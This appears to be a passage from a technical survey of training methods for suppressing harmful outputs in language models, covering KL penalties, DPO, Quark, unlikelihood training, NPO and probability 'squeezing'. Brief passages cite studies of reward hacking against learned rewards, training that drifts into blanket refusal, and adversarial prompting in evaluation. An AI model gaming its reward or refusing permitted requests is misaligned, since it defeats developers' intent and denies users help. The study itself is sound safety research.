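With k1 in the loss, the penalty contributes only ∇ log π, which averages to zero, so it adds only noise while the developer believes it is active. Shah and colleagues leave out k2. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that k2 in the loss gives an unbiased gradient, even though its value is biased, because ∇k2 equals log(π/π₀) · ∇ log π, the same expression that k1 contributes in the reward. This holds when the log ratio is for a whole reply. Applied token by token, k2 ignores how an early token affects drift later in the reply.

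GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, where it acts like a forward KL penalty. Forward KL becomes infinite as a threat's probability approaches zero, so the penalty limits how far training can suppress the threat, an effect that mathematics benchmarks would not show. If each of the four replies is one token and the advantages are not divided by their standard deviation, the optimum at β = 0.1 leaves the threat at 0.46 percent, compared with 2.4 in a million under reverse KL. Lowering β to 0.01 reduces the forward KL residual only to about 0.05 percent, because for small β the residual is roughly β times the original probability. A real run may end elsewhere, since the penalty raises the threat's probability only when a batch contains a threat. Sabbaghi and colleagues use k3 in the loss for their safety training, and the reverse KL formula would give the wrong β for anyone doing the same.

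### Testing the estimators

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding each correct final answer. They used RLOO with five replies per prompt and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. To see whether the benefits transferred, they tested the models on college physics, chemistry and biology as well as mathematics.

Putting k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β. Putting k1 in the loss was unstable at some settings for both models. Where it was stable, Qwen performed about as well as with no penalty, as expected from a gradient that averages zero. The other two methods were stable, and k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, scores with k1 in the reward were on average 6 percent higher in mathematics and 19 percent higher in the sciences, in relative terms. For Llama, the gains were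 16 percent in mathematics and 4 percent in the sciences.

Another test supports the gradient explanation. Putting an estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient, and k3 used this way outperformed k3 in the loss alone. Using k3 in the loss also kept forward KL lower, as expected if it acts like a forward KL penalty, but the researchers say this does not explain the difference in scores.

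Large training systems often generate replies with an outdated copy of the model so that hardware does not sit idle. None of the four combinations then has a correct gradient. But when Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on number puzzles this way, using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, with a β of only 0.005, stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty.

These results make k1 in the reward a sensible default, and common training libraries such as VeRL and OpenRLHF have settings for it. Lower values of β gave better scores in mathematics, and training without a penalty did best in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code. The results do not show how strong the penalty should be for suppressing harmful outputs, because all the rewards came from checking answers and none of the tests measured harm.

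### Choosing β and resetting the reference model

The formula that gives β from an acceptable failure rate assumes that training reaches the reverse KL optimum. In practice, developers also try several values of β. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports doing this with Pythia 1B, a small model trained with a learned reward to summarise posts. Higher values kept the model closer to the reference but restricted its search for better replies. The paper argues that the penalty controls how far a model moves but does not distinguish useful changes from harmful ones.

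Early implementations often adjusted β during training. A controller measured the KL divergence, raising β if it was above a target and lowering β if it was below. Most modern implementations keep β fixed, according to Lambert. An adaptive β suits suppression only if the target is small. In the running example, exact removal of the threat gives a divergence of 0.051 nats. If the target were 0.5 nats, the controller would keep lowering β after the threat had gone, until the model drifted in some other way. Always refusing gives a divergence of 0.51 nats, so this target would allow almost complete over-refusal.

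Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current model. At the optimum, each round of training divides the odds of a threat by e^(1/β), so n rounds at one value of β produce the same model as a single round at β/n. Four rounds at β = 2 reduce the probability of a threat from 5 percent to 0.7 percent, just as one round at β = 0.5 does. Resetting therefore loosens the penalty gradually, and each round amplifies the reward model's errors again. Developers who reset should keep the original reference model to measure total drift.

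Huang and colleagues tested a reset on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, resuming training from the model's best checkpoint and using that checkpoint as the new reference. This worked better than keeping the original base model as the reference, which made performance deteriorate quickly, but no value of β gave both stability and continued improvement. With β between 0.001 and 0.1, scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition still fell, though later than without a penalty. With β at 1, they stayed flat.

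### Why reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Many developers who train models to solve mathematics and coding problems now omit the KL penalty. Lambert's examples include Magistral, Skywork OR-1 and Open-Reasoner-Zero. These training runs are longer than earlier RLHF runs, and their reward is harder to exploit because software checks the answers. Without the penalty, the model can explore further from its starting point, and the developer does not need to keep a reference model in memory.

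A KL term in the reward also discourages long reasoning, because the penalty adds up over tokens. A 5,000-token solution that drifts from the reference model by 0.001 nats per token accumulates 5 nats. Huang and colleagues say this is why recipes for training reasoning models often move the term to the loss. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept the penalty but set β to only 0.001.

Most of these reasons are weak when the goal is to suppress harmful outputs. A harm judge is usually a learned model that misses some harm, so its reward is easier to exploit than a check against a known answer. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a controlled study from 2023 in which a learned reward kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the rating from a stronger reward model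 rose at first and then fell.

Exploration is also less valuable here than for a reasoning model, which may need to discover solutions it almost never produces. The reference model in the running example already gives an acceptable reply 95 percent of the time. And if the reward only separates threats from other replies, nothing in the objective stops the model from always refusing once the penalty is removed.

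Lambert, however, reviews studies suggesting that training on a model's own samples protects its existing abilities even without a penalty. In a navigation task, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under an unfamiliar set of directions from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3 percent. But that task had a checkable reward, so it does not show what happens when the judge is wrong.

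Wang and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they train against a learned reward. Their method has no KL penalty in its objective, yet its peak score from a held-out reward model was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. It adds a bonus to the reward to hedge against errors in the reward model, and still uses KL divergence to decide how much to hedge. The penalty can therefore be replaced, but a developer who removes it and changes nothing else loses protection that suppression needs. Keeping it requires memory for one extra model, which is usually worthwhile when a learned judge supplies the reward.

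### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same penalised objective but needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Its data are pairs of replies in which one is preferred, such as a calm email over a threat. The derivation begins by solving the formula for π* for the reward:

r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β · log Z.

The standard reward model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term β · log Z, which is the same for both replies, cancels. This is fortunate, because nobody can compute Z for a real language model. Replacing π* with the model being trained gives the difference

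d = β · log( π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ).

DPO then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) ).

Before training, d is zero and the loss is 0.693. If the email's probability stays at 0.25 while the threat's falls from 0.05 to 0.01, then at β = 0.1, d is 0.161 and the loss is 0.616. The gradient raises the email's log-probability and lowers the threat's, and is larger for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on d, so it can fall even when both replies become less likely.

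DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and needs less compute. The developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says halves peak memory use. He recommends DPO as a starting point for most practitioners, although several comparisons found that reinforcement learning performs slightly better. For suppression, DPO's main weakness is that it learns only from the recorded pairs, so it will miss any new kind of threat that the model starts producing during training, which on-policy sampling may catch.

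### Quark and the early toxicity results

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) was one of the early demonstrations that reward-based training could greatly reduce toxic text, and it used a KL penalty. The method samples continuations, scores them and sorts them by reward into five equal groups. It then trains the model to reproduce each group after a special token for its reward level, while penalising forward KL from the original model. Repeating this with new samples improves the top group. At test time, the developer supplies the token for the highest reward.

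The researchers trained GPT-2 large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection designed to draw out toxic continuations. The reward came from Google's Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is. For testing, the model wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The researchers also built a PPO version with a KL penalty and tested all the models on short-story prompts that were not used in training. They measured fluency by perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable.

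| Model | Average of the highest toxicity score in 25 | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Same chance on story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.610 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.048 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.018 |

If every prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, these figures would mean that Quark reduced the rate of toxic continuations from about 2.9 percent to 0.14 percent, and PPO reduced it to 0.18 percent. Both methods removed most of the measured toxicity, and Quark lost less fluency than PPO. The Perspective API supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the figures may miss toxicity that it does not detect.

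Human ratings only partly support Quark's advantage over PPO. On RealToxicityPrompts, raters judged Quark less toxic in 12 percent of comparisons and PPO less toxic in 12 percent, although the paper's text reports that Quark did better. On the story prompts, they judged Quark less toxic in 15 percent and PPO in 8 percent. They also found Quark more fluent on both sets of prompts.

Raising the weight of the KL penalty from the default of 0.05 improved fluency but slightly increased toxicity. On validation prompts, removing the penalty gave a 3.1 percent chance of a toxic continuation and a perplexity of 13.29. Penalising the exact KL divergence for each token gave a 3.5 percent chance and a perplexity of 12.72.

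An approximate penalty based on sampled tokens gave 3.8 percent and 13.86, worse than no penalty on both measures. Lu and colleagues suspected that noise was the cause, which fits the later finding that using k1 in the loss adds noise but does not, on average, pull the model towards the reference model.

Lu and colleagues also combined their method, Quark, with unlikelihood training to reduce repetition in a smaller GPT-2 model. Repeated two-word sequences made up 40 percent of the text with Quark alone, 24 percent with unlikelihood training alone and 19 percent with both. Human raters scored the combination 29 percent higher for overall quality than unlikelihood training alone.

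## Training with an unlikelihood loss

Unlikelihood training needs no reward model and, in its simplest form, no sampling. The developer marks unwanted tokens in a dataset, applies the loss −log(1 − p) to them and the ordinary training loss to the rest, and chooses α, the relative weight of the two losses. The hard part is deciding which tokens to mark, because the loss affects some tokens in a bad reply much more strongly than others, and often these are not the tokens that make the reply bad.

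### Token-level and sequence-level losses

Welleck and colleagues defined the loss separately for each position in a text. The developer supplies a set of unwanted next tokens, called negative candidates, and training minimises

−α · (sum over candidates c of log(1 − p(c))) − log p(correct token),

where every probability depends on the preceding text. The last term is the ordinary likelihood loss. Their candidates were the earlier tokens of the passage, except the correct next token.

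Ordinary training already lowers the probability of unwanted tokens at such a position, because raising the correct token's probability takes probability from all the others. It lowers an unwanted token's logit in proportion to the token's probability, and the unlikelihood term adds α times that amount, so α = 1 doubles the decrease. A threat that someone has marked as bad has no correct tokens to raise, so only the unlikelihood term lowers the probability of its tokens.

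The token-level loss trains only on text that people wrote, but a deployed model continues its own text, including its mistakes, so Welleck and colleagues added a sequence-level loss. The model reads 50 tokens of a passage and writes the next 100. The software then marks each token that belongs to a repeated phrase, and training applies −log(1 − p) to the marked tokens. About half the updates used this loss, and the rest used the loss from the model's earlier training. The table gives results on Wikipedia text when the model always picks the most likely next token.

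| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | |

Training on the model's own text reduced repetition more than the token-level loss did, and did not raise perplexity. Human raters preferred the model trained with both losses to the ordinary model in 82 percent of comparisons. A developer can follow the same steps to suppress harmful text, using a classifier or a person to mark it.

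A higher α suppresses penalised tokens more strongly but makes the model less fluent. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, gave each penalised token its own weight in addition to α, to stop a chatbot from overusing common words. The most common words made up 40 percent of human text but 49 percent of the chatbot's. With α at 10, their share fell to 46 percent and perplexity rose from 11.4 to 11.9. With α at 1,000, the share matched the human figure, but perplexity reached 14.4. These values of α would not carry over to harmful text, because the token weights change the scale of the loss. A developer could use similar weights to penalise tokens less when the classifier is unsure about them.

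### How hard each objective pushes

If we treat the threat in the running example as a single output with probability p and logit z, the softmax formula gives p(1 − p) as the derivative of p with respect to z. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to z for any objective that depends on p.

If the threat earns a reward of 0 and everything else earns 1, the average reward is 1 − p. Maximising it lowers z with a gradient of magnitude p(1 − p). The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), has a derivative of 1/(1 − p) with respect to p. Multiplying this by p(1 − p), the derivative of p with respect to z, gives a gradient of p. Negative likelihood training minimises log p, whose derivative is 1/p, so its gradient is 1 − p.

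| Probability of the threat | Expected reward, p(1 − p) | Unlikelihood, p | Negative likelihood, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

These objectives depend on the logits only through p, so their gradients are all multiples of the gradient of p and differ only in scale. A gradient step on any of them lowers the threat's logit and raises the other replies' logits in proportion to their current probabilities.

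Expected reward and unlikelihood push almost equally hard against a rare output, but unlikelihood pushes much harder when the model nearly always does the wrong thing. In the earlier example of a user who pastes in a half-written threat, the reference model complies 90 percent of the time, and unlikelihood pushes ten times as hard. Almost every sampled reply to that prompt earns 0, so reinforcement learning has few good replies to compare with the bad ones.

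Negative likelihood pushes the logit down harder as the output becomes rarer. Suppose the threat starts at a probability of 5 percent and training changes only its logit, with a step size of 0.1. After 1,000 steps, expected reward and unlikelihood each reduce the probability to about 0.85 percent. Negative likelihood reduces it to about 2.5 in a million within 100 steps. It then keeps lowering the logit by nearly 0.1 per step, so by step 1,000 the logit has fallen by about 100 and the probability is about 2 × 10^−45.

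The gradient of the unlikelihood loss shrinks as the threat becomes less likely, which protects the model but also slows training. At the same step size, reducing the threat's probability to 0.1 percent takes almost 10,000 steps with α at 1, or about 1,000 with α at 10.

### Why negative likelihood can wreck a model

Minimising log p is ordinary training run backwards, so researchers also call it gradient ascent. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the objective has no lower bound, since training can always improve it by pushing p closer to zero. The extra 900 steps in the calculation above changed one logit and did no harm, but in a real network they would keep changing parameters that the model uses for every other prompt.

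In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) observed the damage while studying unlearning, which means making a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on invented biographies of 200 authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. With gradient ascent alone, general ability quickly dropped to zero and the model wrote gibberish. When they tried to make it forget 1 percent of the authors, forgetting was best at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply. A developer can stop training early, but the best stopping point varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

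Negative likelihood has a sound derivation if the bad outputs come from the model itself. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) differentiated the probability that a chatbot's reply is bad. The result is the gradient of log p for bad replies, averaged over all the model's replies, with good replies counted as zero. A threat with probability p appears in a fraction p of the samples and contributes a push of 1 − p each time, so the average push is p(1 − p), the same as for expected reward. The danger comes from a fixed dataset, which presents the threat at every update however rarely the model now produces it.

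He and Glass used a fixed list of 500 malicious sentences but added a stopping rule. For each sentence, a search algorithm looked for an input that would make the chatbot likely to produce it. Training then lowered the sentence's probability after that input, alternating with updates on ordinary dialogue, and stopped once the probability fell below a threshold. In a model trained on technical-support chats, the search succeeded for 16.4 percent of the sentences before this training and for none afterwards, while perplexity rose only from 59.5 to 60.4. In a model trained on film subtitles, the success rate fell from 40.7 to 5.8 percent and perplexity rose from 70.8 to 77.9. These were small recurrent networks, but the results show that negative likelihood is usable with a stopping rule.

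### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) builds the stopping into the loss. Zhang and colleagues derived it from DPO by deleting the preferred reply, which leaves

loss = (2/β) · log( 1 + (π(y)/π₀(y))^β ).

This loss is always above zero, so it has a floor that log p lacks. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits the method's stability to that floor. The gradient shows the effect more directly. It equals the negative likelihood gradient multiplied by

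2 / ( 1 + (π₀(y)/π(y))^β ).

The multiplier is 1 at the start of training and shrinks as the reply becomes rarer than it was in the reference model. The parameter β, which comes from DPO, sets how quickly it shrinks. If the threat's probability falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, the multiplier is 0.33 at β = 1 but still 0.92 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent, so a small β offers little protection on a short output. The multiplier shrinks much faster for long replies because their probabilities fall faster. If every token in a 100-token reply becomes half as likely, the multiplier at β = 0.1 is 0.002.

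The strength of NPO's push against an output depends on the output's probability relative to its starting value, whereas the strength of unlikelihood's push depends on the absolute probability. For an output that starts with a probability of 0.1 percent, the initial push is 0.999 under NPO and 0.001 under unlikelihood with α = 1. NPO is therefore better suited to suppressing specified outputs that are already rare.

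Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple classification model, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. In the biography experiments, they counted forgetting as successful if a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one retrained without the deleted authors. When 5 percent of the authors were deleted, only versions of NPO passed. At 10 percent, NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors was the only method that passed and also kept most of the model's general ability. Increasing the weight on the ordinary loss, up to 2, improved both forgetting and general ability, perhaps because this loss preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts.

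NPO slows the damage but doesn't always prevent it. *Unlearners Can Lie* still groups it with gradient ascent among methods that severely reduce general ability and produce unwarranted "I don't know" answers. The biography test measures whether a model resembles one that never learned a fact, and suppressing threats doesn't require that resemblance.

### Pressure on ordinary words

The gradient comparison treated the threat as one token. In practice, developers apply the loss to each token of a bad reply, so it pushes hardest against the tokens the model was most sure of. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Negative Self-Distillation* and warn that tokens with probabilities above 0.9 are mostly punctuation, prepositions and fixed phrases. The table shows the push on each token of "Watch your back", using the reference model's probabilities.

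| Token | Probability | Loss on each token | Loss on the whole reply | Pei and colleagues' bounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.025 |
| your | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.020 | 0.124 |
| back | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.011 | 0.111 |

The threat first differs from the safe replies at "Watch", but the per-token loss pushes down the probability of "your" six times as hard as that of "Watch". Because "your" also follows "Watch" in harmless sentences such as "Watch your step", the penalty damages the model's ordinary English.

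Applying −log(1 − p) once, to the probability P of the whole reply, correctly pushes hardest on the least probable tokens. The push on each token is P/(1 − P) times one minus the token's probability. But it almost vanishes for long replies. For a 100-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.000003. This is a good reason to apply the loss token by token and find another way to focus it on the right tokens.

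Pei and colleagues pass the loss through a function that turns it into 1/(2 − p), where p is the token's probability. This reduces the gradient with respect to the token's logit to p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², which peaks when p is about two-thirds and falls to zero as p approaches 1. They say this guards against exploding gradients, but by their own derivation the original loss's gradient with respect to a logit never exceeds 1, and only the value of the loss grows without bound. As the table shows, the bounded loss still favours "your" and "back" over "Watch".

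Their other remedy, a gate, addresses the problem more directly. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems to discourage careless reasoning. For each token the model wrote, they compared its probability under the normal prompt with its probability under a prompt describing a careless student. They penalised the token only if the careless prompt made it more likely, in proportion to the difference. A similar gate for threats would use a hostile prompt. It would penalise "Watch" more than "your", which is likely to follow "Watch" under either prompt.

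The resulting models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, gained an average of 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points respectively on seven mathematics tests. The method needed a small KL term, since without it the 4-billion-parameter model drifted and training collapsed partway through. Even with the gate, tokens of style received 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight on average as tokens that mattered to the problem, by the paper's own measure. The ratio was 5.4 for a related method without the gate. The experiments did not include harmful text, so these gains may not carry over to it.

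### Choosing the negatives

Written lists are the easiest source of negative examples, but penalising every word in them can also suppress common words. In their first runs, He and Glass found that words such as "you" and "are" became improbable even in normal conversation, because they appeared in so many of the malicious sentences. They stopped penalising seven tokens, including the end marker, so that in "i hate you" only "hate" received a penalty. In a related experiment on dull replies, penalising the end marker made the chatbot ramble ungrammatically and exempting it made replies extremely short, but reducing its penalty to a tenth avoided both problems.

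A training list also has to include different wordings of its sentences. He and Glass tested their chatbots on a second list of 500 similar sentences not used in training. For a chatbot first trained on telephone conversations, the search succeeded for 27.6 percent of these sentences before training on the original list and 13.4 percent after. Adding 2,000 automatic paraphrases to the training list cut the rate after training to 2.6 percent.

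Classifiers can mark far more text than people can list, but they raise false alarms. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested classifier labelling in a method called SLUNG, described in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They wanted a model that could recognise toxic text, which is useful for moderation, without writing it. A model cannot learn to recognise such text if developers filter all of it out of the training data. They continued training OLMo 1B, an open model whose original data had passed through a toxicity filter, on 4 billion tokens that included 212 million from toxic Reddit documents. They used a classifier's score for each sentence to sort the Reddit tokens into 97 million that were not toxic, 81 million possibly toxic and 34 million definitely toxic.

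One version of SLUNG applied an unlikelihood loss to the definitely toxic tokens. Another "masked" both the definitely and the possibly toxic tokens, so the model read them but was not trained to predict them. Both versions recognised toxic comments better than a model trained normally on the same text, and produced less toxicity. The original model, which had not seen the Reddit documents, was still the least toxic, so the unlikelihood loss only partly offset the effect of the new data.

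Wang and colleagues did not penalise the possibly toxic tokens, because doing so made the unlikelihood version slightly worse. Penalising harmless text by mistake teaches the model to avoid normal language, whereas masking it only wastes a training example. Even with the narrower penalty, the unlikelihood model had a perplexity of 17.91 on harmless Reddit text, compared with 17.14 for masking and 17.19 for training on the non-toxic Reddit sentences alone. All three had the same perplexity on general text. Unlikelihood training therefore made the model worse at predicting harmless text that resembled the penalised text, which a developer who checks only a general benchmark would miss.

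A further test used the invented author biographies, with the authors' names as the unwanted tokens.

| Training of OLMo 1B | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

Unlikelihood training removed the most names, but masking achieved most of the same reduction without a penalty. Both models learned to write "he" or "she" instead of names. Masking is a reasonable choice for new training data when the labels are doubtful. Its loss has no term that lowers the probability of unwanted outputs, so it is less effective against behaviour the model has already learned.

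The third source of negatives is the model's own bad output, as in the sequence-level loss. Using it takes more work because the model must generate the text, which must then be labelled. The advantage is that the loss penalises text the model actually produces, and stops penalising a type of threat once the model no longer produces it.

### Teaching a chatbot not to contradict itself

Li and colleagues were the first to apply the unlikelihood loss to meaning instead of repetition. Their chatbot often contradicted what it had said about itself. They took pairs of sentences that people had already labelled as consistent or contradictory. They trained the model normally on the consistent replies and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of about 110,000 contradictory ones.

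| Type of reply | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the earlier sentence | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Unrelated to it | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Contradicts it | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Ordinary conversation | 11.4 | 11.9 |

Before training, the model gave an unrelated reply a better score than a contradictory one only 18 percent of the time, probably because contradictions reuse many words from the earlier sentence. After training, it did so 78 percent of the time. With a whole conversation as context, the rate rose less, from 37 to 70 percent.

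The model learned to use context rather than just avoid particular words. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said that they do not like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when the speaker had said that they do. Suppressing harmful text requires similar sensitivity to context, since the same words can be a threat in one conversation and a line of fiction in another. However, these tests measured the probability of sentences that the researchers supplied. They did not measure how often the chatbot contradicted itself in its own words, which would correspond to a residual probability.

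### A comparison of pretraining objectives

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared unlikelihood with four other ways of using feedback when training a model from scratch. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Filtering removed documents with poor scores. Conditional training put a "good" or "bad" label before each sentence, then supplied the "good" label at test time. Two other methods gave more weight to text with higher rewards. Unlikelihood used the ordinary loss on sentences that scored above a threshold and −log(1 − p) on each token in the other sentences, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

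The researchers tried each method on three tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for Python code. They also had another language model write adversarial prompts for ten rounds, building on the prompts that had worked best. The table shows the results for unlikelihood training.

| Task | Reduction in unwanted output | Resistance to adversarial prompts | General ability |
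|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | Large | Best of all methods, by a wide margin | Very low accuracy at predicting a passage's last word |
| Personal information | Slight | Worst of the feedback methods | Same accuracy as ordinary training |
| Python style | Slight | Better than ordinary training | Lowest scores for working code |

The paper does not explain why the results depend so much on the task. Penalising individual tokens may suit toxicity better because insults draw on a fairly small vocabulary, whereas names and phone numbers can contain almost any token. The training that protected the model against toxic prompts also made it worse at predicting the last word of a passage, which requires using the text before it. A model that uses earlier text badly may also be harder to steer with a hostile prompt, so some of the apparent robustness could come from this loss of ability.

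Conditional training offered the best overall balance, cutting the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 while keeping the accuracy of ordinary training. As with Quark, one classifier supplied both the feedback and the toxicity scores. Every method's scores were still getting worse after ten rounds of adversarial prompts.

Korbak and colleagues also applied the feedback objectives to models that had already completed half or most of their ordinary training, which is closer to how developers suppress outputs in an existing model. None of these runs matched using conditional training from the start. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at this stage, but left it out of the comparison because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. The study therefore gives no figures directly comparing unlikelihood training with the KL-penalised method.

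## Where the removed probability goes and how to direct it

Unlikelihood training, negative likelihood and a reward of 0 or 1 do not specify which outputs receive the probability they remove. Unless the training objective includes another term to direct it, the softmax function gives the largest share to the outputs the model already produces most often.

### The squeezing effect

If each of the four earlier replies has its own logit, one negative-likelihood step of size 1 lowers the threat's logit by 0.95 (1 minus its probability) and raises every other logit by that reply's own probability. Multiplying each old probability by e to the power of its logit change gives 1.093, 0.321, 0.111 and 0.019. Dividing each of these by their sum, 1.544, gives the new probabilities.

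| Reply | Before | Change in logit | After one step | Minimal targeted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.600 | +0.60 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| Common safe answer | 0.250 | +0.25 | 0.208 | 0.263 |
| Rarer safe answer | 0.100 | +0.10 | 0.072 | 0.105 |
| Harmful answer | 0.050 | −0.95 | 0.013 | 0 |

The threat's probability falls by 0.037, while the refusal's rises by 0.108. The other 0.071 comes from the two safe answers, which were not penalised. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect. The minimal targeted update would have slightly raised the probabilities of both safe answers. After five of these steps, the refusal has a probability of 0.98, although no label or reward favoured refusing.

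For small steps, a short rule determines which replies gain. An unpenalised reply becomes more likely only if its probability exceeds

(sum of the squares of all the probabilities) − (probability of the penalised reply).

In the example this threshold is 0.435 − 0.05, or 0.385, and only the refusal is above it. The rule accounts for two tendencies that Ren describes. Squeezing is worse when the model strongly favours one output, because the sum of squares is then large. It is also worse when the penalised output is already unlikely, as it usually is in suppression, because little is subtracted from that sum. By contrast, when a user pastes in a half-written threat and the model completes it 90 percent of the time, the threshold is below zero and all three safe replies gain probability.

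Changing the loss alone does not help much. The gradients of the three objectives are multiples of one another, so with small steps they move these four logits along the same path at different speeds. By the time any of them has cut the probability of the threat to 0.001, the probability of the refusal is about 0.88 and that of talking in person has dropped from 0.10 to about 0.03. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole replies, where probability gathers on the most likely reply.

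### Pulling the proportions back

The single step in the table moves the model 0.038 nats from the reference model in reverse KL. Cutting the threat by the same amount while keeping the safe replies in proportion to one another would move it only 0.021 nats, and so incur a smaller KL penalty. With β at 0.1, subtracting the penalty from a reward of 1 gives 0.983 for the refusal, 1.018 for the calm email and 1.033 for talking in person. Further training therefore raises the probabilities of the last two relative to the refusal until all three have changed by the same factor.

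This works for the unlikelihood loss as well as for average reward, because whatever probability the threat ends up with, the KL divergence is smallest when the other replies keep their old proportions. The loss and β then determine only how much probability the threat keeps. Negative likelihood is an exception because it has no minimum for training to converge to.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), who train models on mathematics problems in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, find the KL penalty too rigid. It pushes the model to stay as uncertain as the reference model, which makes it harder for the model to become more confident in correct answers. When they fed Qwen2.5-Math-7B correct solutions to 1,000 problems, its most likely next token matched the solution 83.8 percent of the time, and its eight most likely tokens included the right one 97.5 percent of the time. So whenever their method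 penalises a token, it also raises the combined probability of the reference model's eight most likely tokens, excluding the penalised one. They report up to 6 percent better first-attempt accuracy than with a KL penalty.

Their objection is weaker for suppression, where a developer usually wants the old proportions among safe replies. The alternative would not restore those proportions, because raising a combined probability lifts each favoured token's logit in proportion to its current probability, which is the same rule that causes squeezing. The eight favoured tokens may also include other harmful ones.

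### Squeezing in preference training

DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply, can avoid this squeezing only up to the first token at which the two replies differ. Until then, both replies share the same preceding text, so if training raises the email and lowers the threat by equal amounts, the effects on every other logit cancel. After that, each token has its own context, and nothing offsets the squeezing from the negative updates.

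Ren tracked the probabilities of many kinds of reply while training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. Prolonged DPO made the preferred replies less likely as well as the rejected ones. The probability of ungrammatical strings that had never appeared in training also fell quickly. Probability rose for the string built by taking the model's most likely token at every position, which need not be a sensible reply. Ren suggests that this concentration of probability helps explain why heavily trained models get stuck repeating phrases.

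Ren proposes fine-tuning the model on both replies before DPO, so that the rejected one is no longer improbable when the negative updates begin. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT rated the resulting model's answers better than the ordinary model's 69 percent of the time, and Claude did so 60 percent of the time. The remedy is awkward for suppression because it first trains the model to write threats. Ren acknowledges this danger and suggests fine-tuning on a wide range of acceptable replies instead.

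### How training to refuse can reduce refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study the fall in the probability of preferred replies, which they call likelihood displacement. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good replies, but harmful if it moves to replies with the opposite meaning.

In their simplest experiment, they trained each model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability. Using only one prompt and one-token answers rules out several earlier explanations, such as conflicts between training examples.

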